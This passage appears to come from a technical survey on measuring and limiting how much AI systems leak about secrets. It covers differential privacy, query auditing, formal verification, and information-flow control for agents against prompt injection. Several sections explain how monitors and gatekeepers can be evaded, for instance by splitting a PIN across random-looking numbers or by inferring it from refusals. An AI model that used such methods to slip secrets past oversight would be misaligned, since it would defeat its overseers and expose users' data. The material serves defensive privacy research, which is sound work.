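A designer who cannot search for the most revealing prompt can instead add enough randomness to the answers that no prompt reveals much. The designer can then set a leakage budget, which is a fixed limit on total leakage. The system counts each output against this budget using an upper bound on what the output could leak. Differential privacy provides that bound in advance, for any query and any attacker.

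Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, define it for a database in which each row holds one person's data. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two databases that differ in a single row. A randomized system $M$ is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of outputs,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S]$$

At ε = 0.1, the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 1.105, so including Anna's record can raise the probability of any output by at most 10.5%. The same limit applies to the probability of any consequence of the output, such as an insurer refusing to cover her.

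Social scientists used a method of this kind for surveys about illegal behaviour. Each participant tosses a coin and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If it lands heads, they toss again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A guilty participant says "yes" with probability 3/4 and an innocent one with probability 1/4. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. Nobody can be sure from a "yes" that a participant is guilty, but the researcher can still estimate how common the behaviour is by doubling the share of "yes" answers and subtracting 1/2. If 35% say "yes", about 20% are guilty.

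The usual way to protect a count is to add random noise from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetrical with a sharp peak at zero. One person's record changes a count by at most 1, and noise with an average size of 1/ε is enough to hide that change at level ε. Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, gives the example of an employer who sees how many staff are receiving cancer treatment. If the number rises the day after an employee took time off for a medical appointment, the employer can guess that this employee is being treated for cancer. If each count has noise of about 10, the employer can learn very little from a rise of 1.

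### Adding up ε

When a system uses new randomness for each answer, the probability of a series of answers is the product of their separate probabilities. The ratios multiply, so the values of ε add up:

$$\frac{P(y_1,\dots,y_k \mid D)}{P(y_1,\dots,y_k \mid D')} = \prod_{j=1}^{k} \frac{P(y_j \mid D)}{P(y_j \mid D')} \le e^{\varepsilon_1 + \dots + \varepsilon_k}$$

A hundred answers at ε = 0.1 therefore cost 10 in total, and $e^{10}$ is about 22,000.

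Steinke shows that no tighter limit holds for every possible series of answers. Suppose Anna's record adds 1 to each of the 100 counts. The evidence about her reaches its maximum only if the noise is positive all 100 times, and the probability of that is less than 1 in $10^{30}$. Usually some answers are evidence that her record is in the database and others are evidence that it isn't.

A weaker guarantee, (ε, δ)-differential privacy, ignores such rare events:

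$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

Roughly speaking, δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. Dwork and Roth prove that $k$ answers, each ε-differentially private, together satisfy this definition with

$$\varepsilon' = \sqrt{2k \ln(1/\delta)}\;\varepsilon + k\varepsilon(e^{\varepsilon} - 1)$$

This is the advanced composition theorem. For 100 answers at ε = 0.1 and a δ of 0.00001, the two terms are 4.80 and 1.05, so the total is 5.85, compared with 10 from simple addition. The second term limits the average evidence that the answers provide. The first allows for chance variation around that average, which grows only with the square root of the number of answers. For 1,000 answers, the theorem gives 25.7 and simple addition gives 100. For ten answers, the theorem gives 1.62, which is worse than the 1 from simple addition. The theorem holds even if the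 attacker chooses each query after seeing the earlier answers.

*The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013) gives the best possible rule for a designer who knows only the ε and δ of each answer. This rule lowers the total for the 100 answers to about 4.3. According to *The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy* (2015), advanced composition typically gives values 30% to 40% above this optimum. If the designer also knows what kind of noise the system adds, numerical methods can lower the total further. Meiser and Mohammadi (2018), in *Tight on Budget?*, developed one for systems that must withstand thousands or even millions of observations.

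A designer has to keep δ very small. Dwork and Roth warn that if δ is around 1 divided by the number of people in the database, a system can publish a few people's complete records and still satisfy the definition. The assistant that prints its access code in one reply out of 10,000 would be acceptable at δ = 0.0001.

### From ε to bits

To compare ε with min-capacity, suppose a system protects every pair of secret values at level ε, not just pairs of databases that differ in one row. For the PIN, this means that no output is more than $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely under one PIN as under another. Choose any PIN and call it $x_0$. Then the largest entry in each column of the channel is at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the entry for $x_0$, and the entries for $x_0$ add up to 1:

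$$\sum_y \max_x P(y \mid x) \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon} \sum_y P(y \mid x_0) \;=\; e^{\varepsilon}$$

Min-capacity is the base-2 logarithm of the left-hand side, so it is at most ε log₂ e, or about 1.44ε bits. *Statistic Maximal Leakage* (2024) uses the same argument for a related measure.

A total of ε = 10 therefore allows 14.4 bits, which is more than the 13.3 bits in the PIN, so adding up ε for the 100 answers gives no guarantee of protection for this secret. The advanced theorem gives a tighter bound for the same answers. Under (ε, δ)-differential privacy, the chance of a correct guess is at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the initial chance, plus δ. This is about 3.5% with ε = 5.85, and less than 1% with the optimal value of 4.3.

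The limit on ε also applies to every individual output. No output can multiply the probability of any PIN by more than $e^{\varepsilon}$, so each one's pointwise score is at most 1.44ε bits. A low min-capacity doesn't limit individual outputs in this way. If an assistant prints its 16-bit access code in one reply out of 100 million, its min-capacity is only about 0.001 bits, but it does not satisfy differential privacy for any finite ε, because a reply containing that code would be impossible if the code were different. *Differential Privacy versus Quantitative Information Flow* (2010) concludes from such examples that differential privacy is a strictly stronger requirement than low capacity.

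This strength is a problem when the output has to depend on one secret. Suppose a checker accepts the right PIN 99% of the time and each wrong PIN one time in 10,000. The ratio of these probabilities is 9,900, so ε is at least 9.2. A checker with ε = 1 that accepted the right PIN 99% of the time would have to accept each wrong one at least 36% of the time. Differential privacy works best for totals and averages, where no single record changes the answer much, but an assistant that consults its user's calendar is more like the PIN checker.

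### Noise in the answers and noise in the training

Adding the same amount of noise to every answer doesn't protect data for long unless the system also limits the number of answers. *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice* (2018) simulated a database of 100 people, each with a secret bit. An attacker asked how many people in various subsets had a 1, and the system added noise with a standard deviation of 4 to each answer. The attacker used linear programming to find bits that fitted the noisy answers, and got more than 95% of them right on average after 1,150 queries and more than 99% after 2,050. Overly accurate answers to too many questions destroy privacy whatever the method of protection, a principle Dwork and Roth call the Fundamental Law of Information Recovery.

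To stay within a fixed leakage budget, a system that adds noise to each answer must eventually stop answering or make later answers less accurate. The same budget may cover far more queries if the designer knows them all in advance or can coordinate the noise between them. But the budget is finite, and users of a language model rarely announce their questions in advance.

Private training avoids this problem. At each training step, the usual method, DP-SGD, limits how much any one example can alter the model and adds noise to the update. Each step uses part of the budget, and the developer can calculate the total ε when training ends. The finished model counts as a single differentially private output.

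Users can then query the model as often as they like without adding to the cost. To see why, let $f$ be anything that turns the trained model into something else, such as a million answers to a million prompts. For any set $S$ of results, let $T$ be the set of models that $f$ turns into a member of $S$. Then

$$\Pr[f(M(D)) \in S] = \Pr[M(D) \in T] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D') \in T] = e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[f(M(D')) \in S]$$

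Here $M(D)$ is the model trained on $D$. If $f$ involves randomness, the same argument applies to each possible random outcome. The limit covers everything anyone could do with the model, so it holds even if the developer publishes the weights. *Comparing privacy notions for protection against reconstruction attacks in machine learning* (2025) applies the same reasoning to min-capacity, which it calls Bayes' capacity. The noise-adding part of DP-SGD determines the limit, and nothing afterwards can raise it.

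*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a 1-billion-parameter model trained with differential privacy from the start, on the same data mixture as Google's Gemma 2 models. Its developers called it the largest open-weight language model trained this way at the time. Other developers have added noise only during fine-tuning, the shorter stage that adapts an existing model to a task. The VaultGemma team warns that calling such a model "private" can create a false sense of security, because the guarantee does not cover the original training data.

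For the same reason, private training does not protect a secret in the model's context. The proof assumes that $f$ uses the private data only through the trained model. If a hospital gives a privately trained model a patient's file and asks for a summary, the summary draws on the file directly, without the noise that protects the training data.

The alternative, private prediction, adds noise when a model answers. It can cover private material that the model receives after training, but it needs a budget. If the system adds noise to the choice of each token, every token uses part of that budget. A 100-token reply at ε = 0.1 per token uses as much as the 100 answers above, so one reply could use up a budget of 10. These totals are worst-case limits. *Auditing Private Prediction* found in tests that much less information leaked to attackers who could not choose the queries than to those with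 full control over them. The operator of a public chatbot has to assume that attackers have full control, because users write the prompts.

### A fact in many documents

The guarantee applies to a change in one record, so its meaning depends on what counts as a record. In Dwork and Roth's example of a social network, a designer could protect a single friendship or everything about one person. Removing a person may remove thousands of friendships.

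For a language model, a record might be one document. Suppose a developer trains a model at ε = 0.5 per document and a woman's phone number appears in 40 of them. To compare the model with one that never saw her number, we have to change all 40 documents. Each change multiplies the permitted ratio by $e^{0.5}$, so 40 changes give a total ε of 20. The factor $e^{20}$ is about 485 million, so the guarantee places no useful limit on how much the model reveals about her number. To protect her as a person, the developer would have to find all the documents about her and treat them as one record.

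Differential privacy also deliberately allows a model to learn facts that many records support. Dwork and Roth imagine a medical study showing that smoking causes cancer. An insurer who already knows that a man smokes may raise his premiums as a result, but the insurer would have done so whether or not the man took part. Differential privacy limits the harm that comes from taking part and leaves the study's conclusions intact.

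### New disguises and old ones

When the same secret appears in many outputs, using new randomness for each one can be more dangerous than reusing the old randomness. *Fresh Keys, Stale Secrets* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies small firms that ask a cloud language model for advice about prices. Software at the firm disguises the figures in each prompt before sending it. The attacker is the company that runs the model, and the outputs are the prompts it receives. The company knows how the disguise works, the industry's typical prices and profit margins, and which prompts come from the same firm.

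Because real firms do not publish their costs, Li and colleagues invented 60 firms, from bakeries to machine shops, and had each ask 16 questions about the same figures. They counted an estimate of a profit margin as correct if it was within 5 percentage points of the true value, and an estimate of a unit cost if it was within 10%. They compared three disguises:

| Disguise | Figure the attacker wants | Correct after 1 prompt | After 16 prompts, new disguise each time | After 16 prompts, same disguise |
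|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace numbers but keep their order | Margin | 23.9% | 53.9% | 24.4% |
| Multiply each figure by its own secret number | Unit cost | 18.9% | 57.2% | 18.9% |
| Multiply all figures by one secret number | Unit cost | 27.8% | 68.9% | 36.7% |

An attacker who ignored the disguised figures and guessed from industry data would get 20% of the margins and 15% of the unit costs right, so the first two disguises would seem to work well in a test on one prompt.

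Disguising the same number in a new way each time can help an attacker. Suppose a firm multiplies a price by a secret number between 0.1 and 10, and the result in one prompt is 800. The true price is then between 80 and 8,000. If the next prompt uses a new multiplier and shows the same price as 15, the true price must also be between 1.5 and 150, so the attacker can narrow it to between 80 and 150. If the firm had reused the first multiplier, the second prompt would have shown 800 again and revealed nothing new.

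Li and colleagues prove that if a firm reuses one disguise for a fixed selection of figures, any number of prompts can reveal no more than a single disguised copy of all of them. The same principle applies in private training, where the trained model takes the place of the disguised copy. This guarantee doesn't help if the first copy already reveals the secret. When all figures shared one multiplier, the ratio of cost to price didn't change, so the attacker recovered every margin from a single prompt.

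Reusing randomness is safe only if the attacker could have worked out the later outputs from a disguised copy that is itself safe to release. In the exclusive-or example, the system reused its coin and revealed the secret because the second output combined the coin with the secret in a new way.

The experiment also covered Preempt, a tool that adds differentially private noise to numbers in prompts. At ε = 2, the share of correct estimates of the margin rose from 18.9% to 51.1% over 16 prompts. Preempt's published code does not fully keep to its nominal ε, because it uses the private number to choose the range of possible outputs. For example, the output 2 is possible for a true value of 99 but not for 100, so seeing a 2 rules out 100. Li and colleagues suggest fixing the range in advance and storing one noisy value for each figure, though they did not test either change.

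The firms are synthetic, so the percentages may not carry over to real businesses. The evidence that reuse is safe is also less certain than the table suggests. Another attacker, which modelled the order-preserving disguise more exactly, gained 5.6 percentage points over 16 prompts with the same disguise, with a confidence interval from −3.3 to 14.4. But the gap between new and reused disguises was much larger and appeared again in a second sample of firms.

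### Refusals that give the answer away

A system can give exact answers instead of adding noise, and refuse any query whose answer would reveal too much in combination with earlier ones. Database researchers call this query auditing. But a refusal can also leak information. Shmatikov's *Query Auditing* describes a database with three secret numbers. An attacker asks for their sum and gets 15, then asks for the largest number, which the system refuses to give. Given the sum, the largest number would reveal another number only if it were 5, because then all three must be 5. The refusal therefore reveals all three numbers to the attacker.

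A gatekeeper that searches replies for a secret has the same weakness. Suppose it blocks any reply that contains the user's PIN. An attacker can ask the assistant to write out the numbers from 0000 to 4999. If the gatekeeper blocks the reply, the PIN is in that range, and if not, it is between 5000 and 9999. Each request like this answers one question in the 14-question search, so the attacker can find the PIN without receiving a reply that contains it.

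As a remedy, Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim (2005) proposed in *Simulatable auditing* that the system should decide whether to refuse using only what the attacker already knows. In Shmatikov's example, the attacker knows that the sum is 15. The system checks whether any three numbers with that sum would make the next answer too revealing. Since 5, 5 and 5 would, it refuses to give the largest number even if the real values are 3, 4 and 8. The attacker could have predicted the refusal, so he learns nothing from it. For the PIN, the equivalent rule is to block every reply that contains a four-digit number, whether or not that number is the PIN.

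The drawback is that the system refuses many harmless queries. With the numbers 3, 4 and 8, the answer "8" would not have revealed the other two. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* instead accounts for what each refusal reveals when auditing later queries.

Refusing a query because the budget has run out is safe in this sense if the amount each query uses does not depend on the secret. If every query uses ε = 0.1 and the limit is 10, everyone can predict that the system will refuse the 101st query.

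Auditing is difficult even without the problem of refusals. The system has to work out what follows from all the earlier answers, which depends on what values the secret could have. Shmatikov gives the example of three equations, x + y + w = 1, y + z = 1 and x + z = 1. They have infinitely many solutions if the unknowns can be any real numbers, but if the unknowns can only be 0 or 1, the only solution is x = 0, y = 0, z = 1 and w = 1. Dwork and Roth add that auditing can require too much computation. Ordinary English is also a very rich query language, and they note that for a sufficiently rich one there may be no procedure that can always tell whether two queries together expose someone.

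### Whose queries count

A budget for each user fails if users can share what they learn. Suppose a hospital lets each account ask for one count at ε = 0.1, with independent noise. The average size of the noise is 10, so a single answer reveals almost nothing about one patient. But if 10,000 accounts ask for the same count and pool their answers, the standard error of the average is only about 0.14. They can then get the count without that patient in the same way and subtract to estimate whether the patient was included. One person with 10,000 accounts could do the same.

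Limits on copying speed also depend on who counts as one user. With 1,000 accounts, the minimum time to copy the one-gigabyte database would fall from 13 years to about five days.

The safest rule is to attach the budget to the secret instead of the person asking, just as a bank blocks a card after a few wrong PINs at a cash machine, no matter who entered them. Every query that depends on the secret then draws on the same budget, and the designer doesn't have to find out which accounts belong together. But one user can use up the budget and lock out everyone else. The hospital could reduce this problem by storing each noisy count and giving the same answer to everyone who asks for it. However, a user who rephrases the question slightly may receive a new answer with new noise, which the system would have to count against the budget.

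The same secret may also be in several systems run by different organizations. Steinke points out that if each release is differentially private with independent noise, the combination is too, and the organizations don't have to coordinate. Dwork and Roth consider a person whose data is in 10,000 databases over his lifetime. They calculate that each database can have an ε of about 1/800 if his total ε is to stay at about 1, except with a probability of $e^{-32}$. Simply adding up the ε values would limit each database to 1/10,000. Either value would make the statistics from a small database almost useless. If one organization publishes exact figures, the others' budgets cannot reverse that leak, but each budget still limits how much its own organization's outputs add.

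### Monitors that read the history

Some safety systems use a monitor that reads earlier messages as well as the latest one before deciding whether to release the next reply. This can catch leaks that checking each reply separately would miss. In the clinic example, the monitor could block the second reply if both replies were in the same conversation. If they went to different accounts, it would also need information linking the accounts.

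Such a monitor is a kind of query auditor, and its refusals can leak information too. Its approval means only that it found nothing wrong in the history, which does not limit how much the approved replies reveal together. If the assistant spreads the PIN over two random-looking numbers, the monitor has to subtract one from the other to detect the leak. A budget's limit holds however the attacker combines the outputs.

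But harmless replies use up a leakage budget just as dangerous ones do, and setting a budget requires a limit on what each reply can leak. For ordinary text without added noise, the only limit available may come from counting the possible replies, which gave 1,661 bits for 100 tokens. If a designer allows 5 bits of leakage about a PIN, to keep the chance of guessing it below 32 in 10,000, the system can answer five yes-or-no questions but cannot write any free-text replies.

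## Stating and proving a leakage limit for a whole system

A designer who decides that a system may leak at most 5 bits about a PIN still has to show that the system keeps to this limit, and watching it run is not enough. Computer scientists call the record of one run a trace. A trace property is a requirement that each trace meets or breaks on its own, such as "no output contains the PIN". Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, pointed out that secure information flow depends on the whole set of traces a system can produce, so it is not a trace property. They treat a trace property as a set of traces and a hyperproperty as a set of sets of traces. A system has a hyperproperty if its full set of traces is one of those sets.

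### How many runs it takes to refute a limit

Even a monitor that can read the secret cannot determine from one run whether a program satisfies noninterference. Suppose the PIN is 7305, the guess is 0000 and a PIN checker answers "access denied". A program that always answers "access denied" can produce the same trace, but it satisfies noninterference and the PIN checker does not. A monitor that has only this trace must therefore be wrong about one of them.

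A second run, with the same guess and the PIN 0000, is enough to show that the checker breaks the rule, because the answer changes and no other run can remove this difference. Verifiers often look for such pairs of runs by self-composition. They join two copies of the program, give them the same public input but separate secrets, and search for a run of the combined program in which the outputs differ.

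A numerical limit takes more runs to refute. For a deterministic system, a limit of $q$ bits on min-capacity allows at most $2^q$ possible outputs, so a tester needs $2^q + 1$ runs with different outputs to refute it. That is 9 runs for a limit of 3 bits and 1,048,577 runs for 20 bits. Eight runs can't refute the 3-bit limit because they show at most eight outputs, and a system with only those outputs would meet the limit.

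Finding runs that show a violation can take much longer than checking them. Suppose a program holds a 16-bit secret, prints it if it is a multiple of 8,192, and otherwise prints 1. Eight of the possible secrets are multiples of 8,192, so the program has nine possible outputs, one more than the 3-bit limit allows. A tester who doesn't know how the program works may have to try nearly all 65,536 secrets to see all nine.

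Yasuoka and Terauchi (2012), in *Quantitative Information Flow as Safety and Liveness Hyperproperties*, worked out which other limits a fixed number of runs can refute, assuming deterministic programs and equally likely secrets. One such limit caps the average number of guesses an output saves the attacker. If a program exceeds a limit of 3 guesses, 17 runs are always enough to show it. For example, 17 runs could show that 13 secrets produce one output and four produce another, which saves the attacker just over 3 guesses.

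By contrast, Yasuoka and Terauchi prove that no fixed number of runs is enough to refute a limit on mutual information if the number of possible secrets has no upper bound. For example, the program that prints multiples of 8,192 has a mutual information of only about 0.002 bits, because it almost always prints 1. If the same nine runs came from a system with just nine possible secrets, the mutual information would be 3.17 bits. A tester who saw only those runs could not tell the two systems apart.

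A limit on Shannon capacity avoids this difficulty. For a deterministic system, Shannon capacity equals min-capacity, so the same $2^q + 1$ runs refute a limit on either one. This is a practical reason to state a limit as a capacity instead of tying it to one prior.

### Checking a limit by counting

To prove that a limit holds, a verifier has to test every secret or analyse the code. Yasuoka and Terauchi show that this analysis can be hard even when every variable in the program is either true or false. For programs without loops, checking a fixed limit on min-entropy leakage is coNP-complete, which makes it as hard as proving that a logical formula has no solution. If the limit is part of the input, the problem is at least as hard as deciding whether more than half of all possible assignments satisfy a formula. For programs with loops, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among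 the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. Fixing the limit gives limited help, because the proof for a limit of $q$ bits joins $2^q + 1$ copies of the program.

Finkbeiner, Hahn and Torfah (2019), in *Model Checking Quantitative Hyperproperties*, avoid the copies by counting. They write a limit of $c$ bits as

$$\forall \pi.\; \#\sigma : O.\; \Box(\pi =_I \sigma) \le 2^c$$

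Here π and σ are runs, $I$ is the public input, $O$ is the observable output, and the square means "at every step". The formula requires that, for every run π, the runs with the same public inputs as π produce at most $2^c$ different output sequences. Each run is a whole history, so the limit covers repeated guesses as well as single ones.

The older method compares copies of the system, and its running time grows exponentially with the number of copies. The counting method needs only enough extra memory to store the count. Finkbeiner and colleagues tested both on a checker for 8-bit passcodes, a circuit with 55 logic gates and nine latches, which store one bit each:

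| Limit | Time when comparing copies | Time when counting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 0.3 seconds | 1 second |
| 3 bits | 1.3 seconds | 2 seconds |
| 4 bits | 97 seconds | 4 seconds |
| 5 bits | over an hour | 8 seconds |
| 6 bits | over an hour | 335 seconds |
| 8 bits | over an hour | over an hour |

Every check that finished found a breach, so the experiment measured how quickly the methods refute a limit and did not prove that any limit holds. *Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties Using Trace Enumeration Relations* (2020) extends the counting approach to systems whose size can vary. One of its examples is Path ORAM, a scheme that hides which parts of memory a program reads, where the size is the number of memory blocks.

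### What a limit on a session has to specify

The formula of Finkbeiner and colleagues compares runs with identical public inputs, which suits an attacker who chooses all his queries in advance. An attacker who adapts his queries to earlier answers can learn much more in a short session, as in the 14-question search for a PIN. Any fixed list of 14 questions about whether the PIN is above some number divides the PINs into at most 15 ranges. The answers therefore leak at most 3.9 bits and the system meets a 4-bit limit, even though the adaptive search reveals all 13.3 bits of the PIN.

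A limit for a session therefore has to hold for every strategy $s$ that an attacker could use to choose his queries. For $n$ queries and a limit of $c$ bits, the requirement is

$$\max_{s}\; \log_2 \sum_{y_1,\dots,y_n} \max_x P_s(y_1,\dots,y_n \mid x) \;\le\; c$$

where $P_s$ gives the probability of each sequence of outputs when the attacker follows $s$. For a deterministic system, the sum is the number of different sequences he could see.

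The designer also has to decide what $x$, $y$ and $n$ stand for. The secret $x$ could be a PIN or the entire private context. This formula uses capacity and needs no prior, but a designer who prefers mutual information has to choose and defend one. The outputs $y$ depend on the observer. The recipient of an email sees only its text, while the operator of a website the agent visits can see which pages it requests and when. The time span matters because a limit that resets with each session lets a PIN leak over several sessions. The limit should last until the PIN changes and, as with a leakage budget, cover everyone's queries.

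### Why the proofs stop short of a language model

The passcode checker has 55 gates, whereas even a small language model such as VaultGemma has a billion parameters. With 100-token prompts and replies, the model has $10^{500}$ possible prompts, and each prompt has its own channel table with $10^{500}$ columns. A developer can calculate one entry in a table by putting a PIN in the context and multiplying the probabilities the model assigns to each token of a reply. Doing this for all 10,000 PINs gives one column, but the min-capacity depends on every column, and the session limit depends on every prompt as well.

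Randomness makes even refuting a limit harder. A program that ignores the secret and prints a random number can produce nine different outputs without leaking anything, so nine different outputs no longer refute a 3-bit limit. The tester has to estimate how the probability of each reply changes with the secret, which takes many runs for every secret. If the developer fixes the random numbers, the model becomes deterministic and nine runs can again be enough to refute the limit, but only for that version of the model.

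*GIF* (2026) proposes measuring how much local information about one part of a model's input is observable in a later output. This measurement could help determine when a system should block a reply. But a capacity limit has to hold for all values of the secret, including those very different from the actual one.

### Labels on data

A designer can prove more about the ordinary software around the model. The simplest approach is to keep the secret out of the model's context. For example, an assistant could write "pay with card 1", and ordinary software could then send the card number to the bank. If nothing the model receives depends on the number, the number cannot affect what the model writes, whatever an attacker asks.

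An AI agent carries out tasks by calling tools, such as functions that read emails or make payments. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, which tracks labels on all the data that an agent handles. Each label records who may read the data and whether it comes from a trusted source. FIDES treats whatever the model writes as if it depended on everything in the model's context. If Alice, Ben and Carla may read one document and Ben, Carla and Dan may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. Before the agent sends anything, ordinary code can check that every recipient may read it.

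One private email in the context would therefore restrict everything the agent did afterwards. To prevent this, FIDES can store restricted data in variables. The planning model receives only a variable's name and can have the contents forwarded without reading them. If the task requires a summary, a separate model without tool access writes one and stores it in another variable.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, also separates the two jobs. One model writes a Python program for the task, and another processes untrusted data (*Can CaMeLs Talk?*, 2026). *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) explains that CaMeL's plan cannot depend on what the tools return, whereas the planning model in FIDES can open a variable and accept tighter restrictions afterwards.

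Costa and colleagues prove a guarantee called explicit secrecy, which is weaker than noninterference. It prevents an agent from copying secret data directly to an unauthorized reader, but not from revealing it through decisions. For instance, ordering a taxi can reveal that a private message mentions a trip, even if the order quotes nothing from the message. The guarantee also doesn't cover leaks through timing or the length of network packets. Costa and colleagues consider noninterference too restrictive because it would essentially forbid an agent from using any tool with public effects after one that might read a secret.

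### What the checks cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and messaging software. The attacks were prompt injections, instructions that an attacker hides in data the agent will read. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent without checks. None succeeded against either the basic agent or FIDES once the checks were on, after Costa and colleagues had removed cases that they considered wrongly scored. FIDES mainly helped the agent finish more of its work under the checks. Without any attacks, the agents completed these percentages of their tasks:

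| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The average over the four environments falls from 84% for the unprotected agent to 50% for FIDES. Better models reduce this loss. With o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%, so the loss is probably even smaller with current models. Some failures are intended, because many of the banking tasks require the agent to follow instructions in an untrusted file, which the checks are meant to prevent.

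Kolluri and colleagues object that such comparisons favor the unprotected agent, because they treat its actions as if a person had approved each one but give the protected agent no human help. Their agent, PRUDENTIA, adds knowledge of the labels and rules to FIDES, so that it can take them into account when planning. It can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of data. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten actions. On AgentDojo, PRUDENTIA completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES without human help, and needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals.

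These experiments counted hijacked agents and finished tasks, not leaked bits. In the tests, FIDES also used variables only for untrusted data, not for confidential data, so the results are only indirect evidence of how much protecting secrets would hinder the agents' work.

### Deciding what to release

Labels cannot determine how much of a private record an agent should pass on once it has permission to read it. *MNC* (2026) points out that such an agent may send another agent more than the task requires, and proposes releasing only specified types of information.

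*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) has a separate language model decide whether a message can be sent. The model compares the proposed message with the protected records and can answer only "SAFE" or "BLOCKED". Very little leaked in the paper's tests, but the model checks one message at a time, so it could miss a PIN split into two random-looking numbers sent separately. *Agent libOS* (2026) is more cautious and lets such classifiers block a message or refer it for review, but never approve it. Each approval covers one exact message to one recipient, and the system does not establish noninterference.

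Kolluri and colleagues prefer to ask the user about individual actions, because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends on the situation. But a user who approves messages one by one can miss what they reveal together.

### Replies from a short list

We can prove a numerical limit on leakage if the model that reads the secret can return only one of $m$ fixed values. Each reply then leaks at most log₂ $m$ bits, and $n$ replies leak at most $n$ log₂ $m$ bits, even if an attacker fully controls the model. With three possible values, three replies can form 27 sequences and leak at most about 4.75 bits, so a 5-bit limit allows three replies but not four. Those three replies can raise the chance of guessing a random four-digit PIN from 1 in 10,000 to at most 27 in 10,000.

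*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) describes enforcing the list with a fixed filter between the model and the tools. The filter replaces any request not on the list with a refusal. The refusal counts as one of the $m$ values, and so does an error message if the observer can distinguish it from the other values.

FIDES can use short replies when a plan depends on private data. If a user wants a calendar entry for any meeting request in his emails, the separate model first checks whether there is one, and the planning model receives only a yes or no. The separate model then extracts the details and stores them in a variable for the calendar tool. Costa and colleagues found that plans depend on private data in this way in 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks and 44% of its banking tasks. The agent they tested did not restrict replies to fixed values, so the completion rates above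 do not show how useful that restriction would be.

The labels in FIDES include the type of each reply, such as yes-or-no, list or free text, but not a running total of the information revealed. Combining two yes-or-no labels gives another yes-or-no label, even though two answers can carry 2 bits. Fourteen replies with this label could together reveal a whole PIN. Costa and colleagues say it would be straightforward for their system to record the history and apply rules to it, so a designer could add a counter.

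*L3M* (2026) describes a meter of this kind for AI agents, though its developers have not implemented it. The meter counts the full length of each outgoing message against every kind of secret the agent has read, because the agent could hide any of these secrets anywhere in the message. A choice from a list counts for less, but only if the recipient already knows what the options mean. If the agent writes the options after reading the secret, their text counts in full, like any other message. The limit fails if information can leave by an unmetered route.

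## Private data in language models: what has been measured

The number of possible outputs a system has sets an upper limit on leakage, but actual leakage may be far lower. A 100-token answer could carry up to 1,661 bits, but an ordinary recipe of that length would probably reveal far less about a PIN. To measure actual leakage, researchers give language models known secrets, train a second program to guess those secrets from the models' answers, and count how often it is right.

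### What a trained decoder can prove

A decoder is the program that guesses the secret from the outputs. Vulnerability after an output is defined as the success rate of an ideal attacker, so a decoder's success rate on new outputs is a lower limit on vulnerability, apart from sampling error. If a decoder guesses a random four-digit PIN correctly 1% of the time, the outputs have raised the chance of a correct guess at least a hundredfold, from one in 10,000, so they leak at least 6.6 bits. If it succeeds only one time in 10,000, the outputs may reveal nothing, or they may contain a pattern that the decoder missed.

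A decoder that assigns a probability to every possible secret also gives a lower limit on mutual information. If $q(x \mid y)$ is the probability it assigns to secret $x$ after output $y$, then

$$I(X;Y) \ge H(X) - \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{q(X \mid Y)}\right]$$

The last term is smallest, and the two sides are equal, when the decoder's probabilities match the true posterior. Any error in those probabilities makes the estimate too low, and it can even be negative, although mutual information never is. In one test that Fairoze and colleagues ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 nano, the last term was between 10.65 and 11.52 bits for a two-digit secret that held only 6.64 bits. The decoder was confidently wrong, so the result doesn't show how much the model leaked.

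Other estimators train a neural network to tell real pairs of secrets and outputs from mismatched ones. They also give lower limits, and some have a maximum possible value. In InfoNCE, a common method, the network has to pick each output's secret from a small batch of candidates. With 32 candidates, the estimate cannot exceed log₂ 32 = 5 bits, even if every output contains the whole PIN.

*F-BLEAU* (Cherubin, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2019) studies how to estimate leakage when the tester can only run the system and see its outputs. Older tools count how often each output appears with each secret, which works for small systems but doesn't help with outputs that were not in the sample. A language model has so many possible replies that almost every one is new, so counting does no better than a blind guess.

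Cherubin and colleagues used machine learning instead. Their simplest method, nearest neighbour, finds the most similar output in the sample and guesses the secret that produced it. They tested it on a simulated system with 100 secrets and 10,000 outputs, where similar outputs tended to come from the same secret. Nearest neighbour needed 333 examples to give an accurate estimate, while counting needed 35,016. On another system, which they had designed to mislead nearest neighbour, it needed 29,863 examples and counting needed 22,908.

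Both methods find the true leakage of any system with finitely many outputs if they have unlimited examples, but no method can guarantee an accurate answer for every system from a limited number. Cherubin and colleagues trace this limit to Wolpert's "no free lunch" theorem. Averaged over all possible systems with equal weight, every learning method, even random guessing, does equally well on outputs that were not in its training data, so a method that does better on some systems must do worse on others.

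Some decoders work far better than chance on language models, because these models are not a random selection from all possible systems. But a developer who finds nothing with ten decoders cannot rule out that an eleventh would succeed. Cherubin and colleagues recommend trying several methods and using whichever converges fastest.

### Eight models told to protect a number

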